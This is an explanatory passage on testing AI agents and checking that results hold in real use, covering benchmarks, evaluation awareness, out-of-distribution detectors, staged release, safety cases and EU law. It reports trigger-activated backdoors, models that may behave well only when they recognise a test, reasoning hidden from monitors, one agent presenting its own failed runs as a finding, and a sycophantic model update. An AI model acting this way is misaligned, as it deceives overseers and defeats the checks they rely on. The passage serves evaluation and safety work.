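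The measured rate still depends on the judge's instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues had 547,156 answers scored under two sets of instructions. 25.4% were classified as unsafe under one set and 4.3% under the other, which came from the original work on emergent misalignment. The division between domains appeared under both, so conclusions about that pattern may hold under different instructions even when the rates change. Anyone who reports a rate should give the scoring instructions and check a sample of the scores by hand.

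Developers can sometimes limit how far a trait spreads beyond the training domain, as well as measure it. Mukherjee's team found that changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly kept the same trade-off, so that a trait that spread less was also learned less in the training domain. Training only the last three layers of the network changed the trade-off. Among models that gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain, those with only the last three layers trained typically gave it 28 percentage points less often elsewhere than those with only the first three trained. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

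Even a thorough test can miss behaviour that depends on a trigger. Betley's team produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a signal, such as a specific word. If that word occurs in one message in 10,000, a test with 299 randomly chosen messages has only about a 3% chance of including it. Varying the format and wording of the questions helps when the trigger resembles the training data, but a tester who does not know the trigger may never find it. A model that recognises tests could also behave well throughout them.

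## Checking that test results hold in real use

Test conditions always differ somewhat from conditions of use, so moving from one to the other is a distribution shift. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is an extreme example of how behaviour can change under this shift. The bound on how far failure rates can rise under a shift applies here too, and it is just as hard to calculate.

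### Where tests and use differ

Test tasks are usually tidier than real work. They come with complete instructions and the necessary files, whereas a manager's request may leave out anything a colleague would already know. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) is meant to preserve this untidiness by using private code licensed from companies. Its tasks include correcting bills and calculating taxes, often across several connected programs. Eight combinations of model and harness made 640 attempts at ten tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding tool, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Because there were only ten tasks, that figure is at best a rough guide to how the model would do on another company's code.

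A task is also more likely to enter a benchmark if a program can check the answer, and developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A test can overstate or understate how often an agent misbehaves if the agent has different tools and permissions in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares how often several models misbehave on computer tasks chosen to provoke misconduct. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI used a generic harness without the automatic review and confirmation rules that its customers normally get. The test may therefore overstate how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves in OpenAI's products. A test may understate misbehaviour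 if a customer gives the agent access to something more valuable than anything in the test, such as the password to a live database.

Users also change their behaviour. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of tasks and the people who check its work catch nine mistakes in ten, so 0.2% of tasks still contain a mistake after checking. After some months of good results, they check less carefully and catch only half. Now 1% of tasks contain a mistake after checking, five times as many, although the agent has not changed.

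### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method. Each task has a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and a model's score is the share it meets. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October round, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

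Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as an important finding about those models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

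A model can easily meet 82% of requirements on average without finishing any task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about once in 74 attempts. Real requirements differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier ones.

Epoch's choice of tasks also partly explains why no model met the standard. Before the October results, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work, so the remaining tasks understate how much of its work models can do.

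The 17-point difference comes from one employer and a small set of tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, a 95% interval for the average difference would exclude zero only if the standard deviation of the per-task differences were below about 25 points. The result is still a good reason not to choose between two models based on a small difference on an index. Epoch graded the work by hand. The models preferred their own output to better human work, so a test that used them as judges could have missed the shortfall entirely.

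### METR's longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on its mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

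Such progress makes measurement expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If a test has too few long tasks, a strong model solves nearly all of them, and evaluators can only extrapolate its horizon.

METR also tested models on tasks that no program can score, such as designing new AI evaluations, and had its own researchers judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Both can be true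 if a design can clear the bar without being useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's results therefore support rapid progress on checkable tasks and slower, less certain progress on tasks that need judgement.

Developers have begun to publish results from using agents inside their own companies. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined how well agents perform on the company's internal work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex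 programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. A 46% success rate implies a horizon of a few hours on this work, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger. He looks at the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and estimates that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. He is right that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, but these ratios depend heavily on the 80% level. A common way to model success on a task of length t is

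P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. Now suppose that 15% of real requests are impossible for any agent, perhaps because a file no longer exists. The 50% horizon falls by only 30%, but the 80% horizon falls by 75%, to a sixteenth of h. A few impossible requests can therefore account for a large part of such a ratio. Naam also had to convert index scores into horizons, which adds uncertainty. OpenAI's researchers give agents increasingly complex work, too, so success in use can rise slowly while the agents improve quickly.

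### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and conversation records came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, while people reached 0.92. This shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it considers the question unprompted.

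Testers therefore also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so many such remarks in early testing of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of awareness of being tested than before.

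Counting remarks gives at best a lower limit. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Both changes also weaken a check METR used on GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

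Good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence because the model might behave differently elsewhere. If a is the share of test runs that the model recognises, the failure rate in the test is

R(test) = a · R(recognised) + (1 − a) · R(unrecognised)

Suppose a model completes 299 trials without a failure. Ordinarily, we could then say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. But if the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only about 30 trials are informative about how it behaves otherwise. The upper bound is then 9.5% for its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test. A model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test could produce the same record, so the record alone cannot distinguish the two.

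If a model behaves better in runs where it mentions being tested, recognising the test may not be the cause. The least realistic scenarios are the easiest to recognise as tests, and they may also be the least likely to prompt misbehaviour. In 2025, Anthropic investigated the effect of recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal signals associated with recognising a test and running the same scenarios again. Misaligned behaviour increased in some of these runs, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved the earlier results, although suppressing the signals may also disturb the model in other ways.

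Another approach is to build tests from real use. OpenAI has taken past conversations with users, removed the last answer and had a new model write its own. Such a test is hard for the model to recognise because nearly all of it is real. The method works less well for agents, because a new agent may take an action that the original one never took, and there is no record of what would have happened next.

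### Permitted conditions and unfamiliar inputs

Since no test covers everything, a developer should state the conditions in which the results apply. Makers of self-driving cars call these the operational design domain, which might be limited to certain streets, daylight and speeds below a set limit. For an office agent, the conditions could include the languages it works in, the tools it may use, its spending limit and the actions that need a person's approval. These conditions are most useful if software can check them during use. For example, software can enforce a €500 limit per payment much more easily than a rule that the agent handle only routine requests.

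When conditions are hard to state, a developer can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel flagged inputs for which a classifier's confidence, measured by its highest predicted probability, was low. This works better than chance, but a network can be confidently wrong, as the small GPT was on nearly solved puzzles.

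Other detectors measure how far an input's activations z are from those of the training data:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average activation in training and Σ describes how the activations vary, so a departure from μ counts for more in directions where the training activations varied little. The check can miss a change that the network does not represent. In the corridor, an agent that follows the lamp may have learned to ignore the mat. If so, its activations look normal when the lamp and the mat are apart, and it walks to the wrong door without triggering an alarm.

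Training a separate model of what familiar inputs look like does not reliably identify unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave a higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on. Zhen Fang and colleagues later proved, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), that no method can detect unfamiliar inputs in general, for instance when they overlap with familiar ones.

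Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so about five alarms in six are false. People who review them may soon stop paying attention. The developer also has to decide what the agent does after an alarm. An office agent can usually wait for a person, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop.

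### Release in stages

A developer can first have the agent propose actions while people carry out their own. This shows how often the agent's proposals differ from people's actions on real requests, but not how the agent would deal with the results of its own mistakes. The developer might then let the agent act for a few users, with approval required for anything hard to undo.

Suppose people would give an agent a million tasks a day and it fails at 0.2% of them. If it is first released for only 1% of these tasks, it fails 20 times on the first day instead of 2,000, which is still enough to notice the problem. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has only about a 1% chance of appearing that day. The first users should also be chosen to resemble later ones, because volunteers tend to be more skilled and more forgiving than later users.

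Access can depend on who the users are as well as how many there are. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all paying customers in November 2026 but made Mythos 5.2, the version without the same safeguards, available only to vetted groups.

Releasing a model in stages helps only if someone measures the right thing at each stage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Users' approval was a particularly poor measure here, because people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used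 to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days.

One objection to staged release is that it experiments on the public. The first users encounter untested behaviour, which may also affect people who never agreed to take part. In October 2023, for example, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

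Staged release is usually defended on the grounds that every release exposes people to some untested behaviour, and a small stage exposes fewer of them. This is a good argument for releasing in stages rather than all at once, but it does not show that the agent should be released at all. The defence is convincing when developers have already done the tests they could do safely, failures are limited and reversible, and users know about the trial and can refuse. If a single failure would cause unacceptable harm, the defence fails, and the developer must either have enough evidence before the first stage or withhold the dangerous ability.

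### Logging and retesting

Users report only the failures they notice and care to report. Suppose they report ten failures in 100,000 tasks, and reviewers then check 500 of those tasks at random and find five failures. The failure rate based on reports is 0.01%, but the estimate from the sample is 1%, or about 1,000 failures in total. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so even its lower end is far above the rate based on reports. A useful log records every task, because the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. It also records the version of the model, the tools and the permissions for each task.

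Testers can turn each failure into a new test, ideally with variations. KataGo remained vulnerable to new variations of the ring even after practising on ring positions.

A developer also has to retest when the harness or tools change, even if the model doesn't. A different harness greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and a change of tools could also lower a score or make new kinds of harm possible. After a change to the model itself, the developer has reason to retest more than the skill it was meant to improve, because training on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated ones (emergent misalignment). It helps to keep some test tasks hidden from the developers, who otherwise tend to adjust the agent until it passes.

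### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. Each main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those on evidence. Suppose a company claims that its warehouse robot will damage goods in at most one task in 1,000:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
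|---|---|---|
| In permitted conditions, it damages goods in at most 0.05% of tasks | 5,990 independent trials without damage | Test warehouses tidier than real ones |
| At most 0.05% of tasks fall outside those conditions | A random sample of tasks from the trial stage | New customers with other kinds of warehouse |
| The robot in use is the one that the company tested | Records of software and parts | An update without a retest |

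In the worst case, the robot damages goods in every task outside the permitted conditions, and the two rates add up to 0.1%. If each of the first two claims holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. Writing the argument down shows these steps, so a critic can challenge a specific one.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, it behaves well although it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument requires testers to have brought out the system's full ability. The third depends more directly on good behaviour in tests, so evaluation awareness weakens it most.

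A safety case can also turn into paperwork that supports a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. With AI, outsiders may not see the evidence. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this, so readers know how much they must take on trust.

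### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial tests. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

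A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, evaluations should be reproducible and a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Testers should match the expected conditions of use, bring out the model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The code generally also requires independent outside evaluators, monitoring after release and a new assessment when changes undermine the old one. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum failure rate. Developers following the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the Commission's AI Office.
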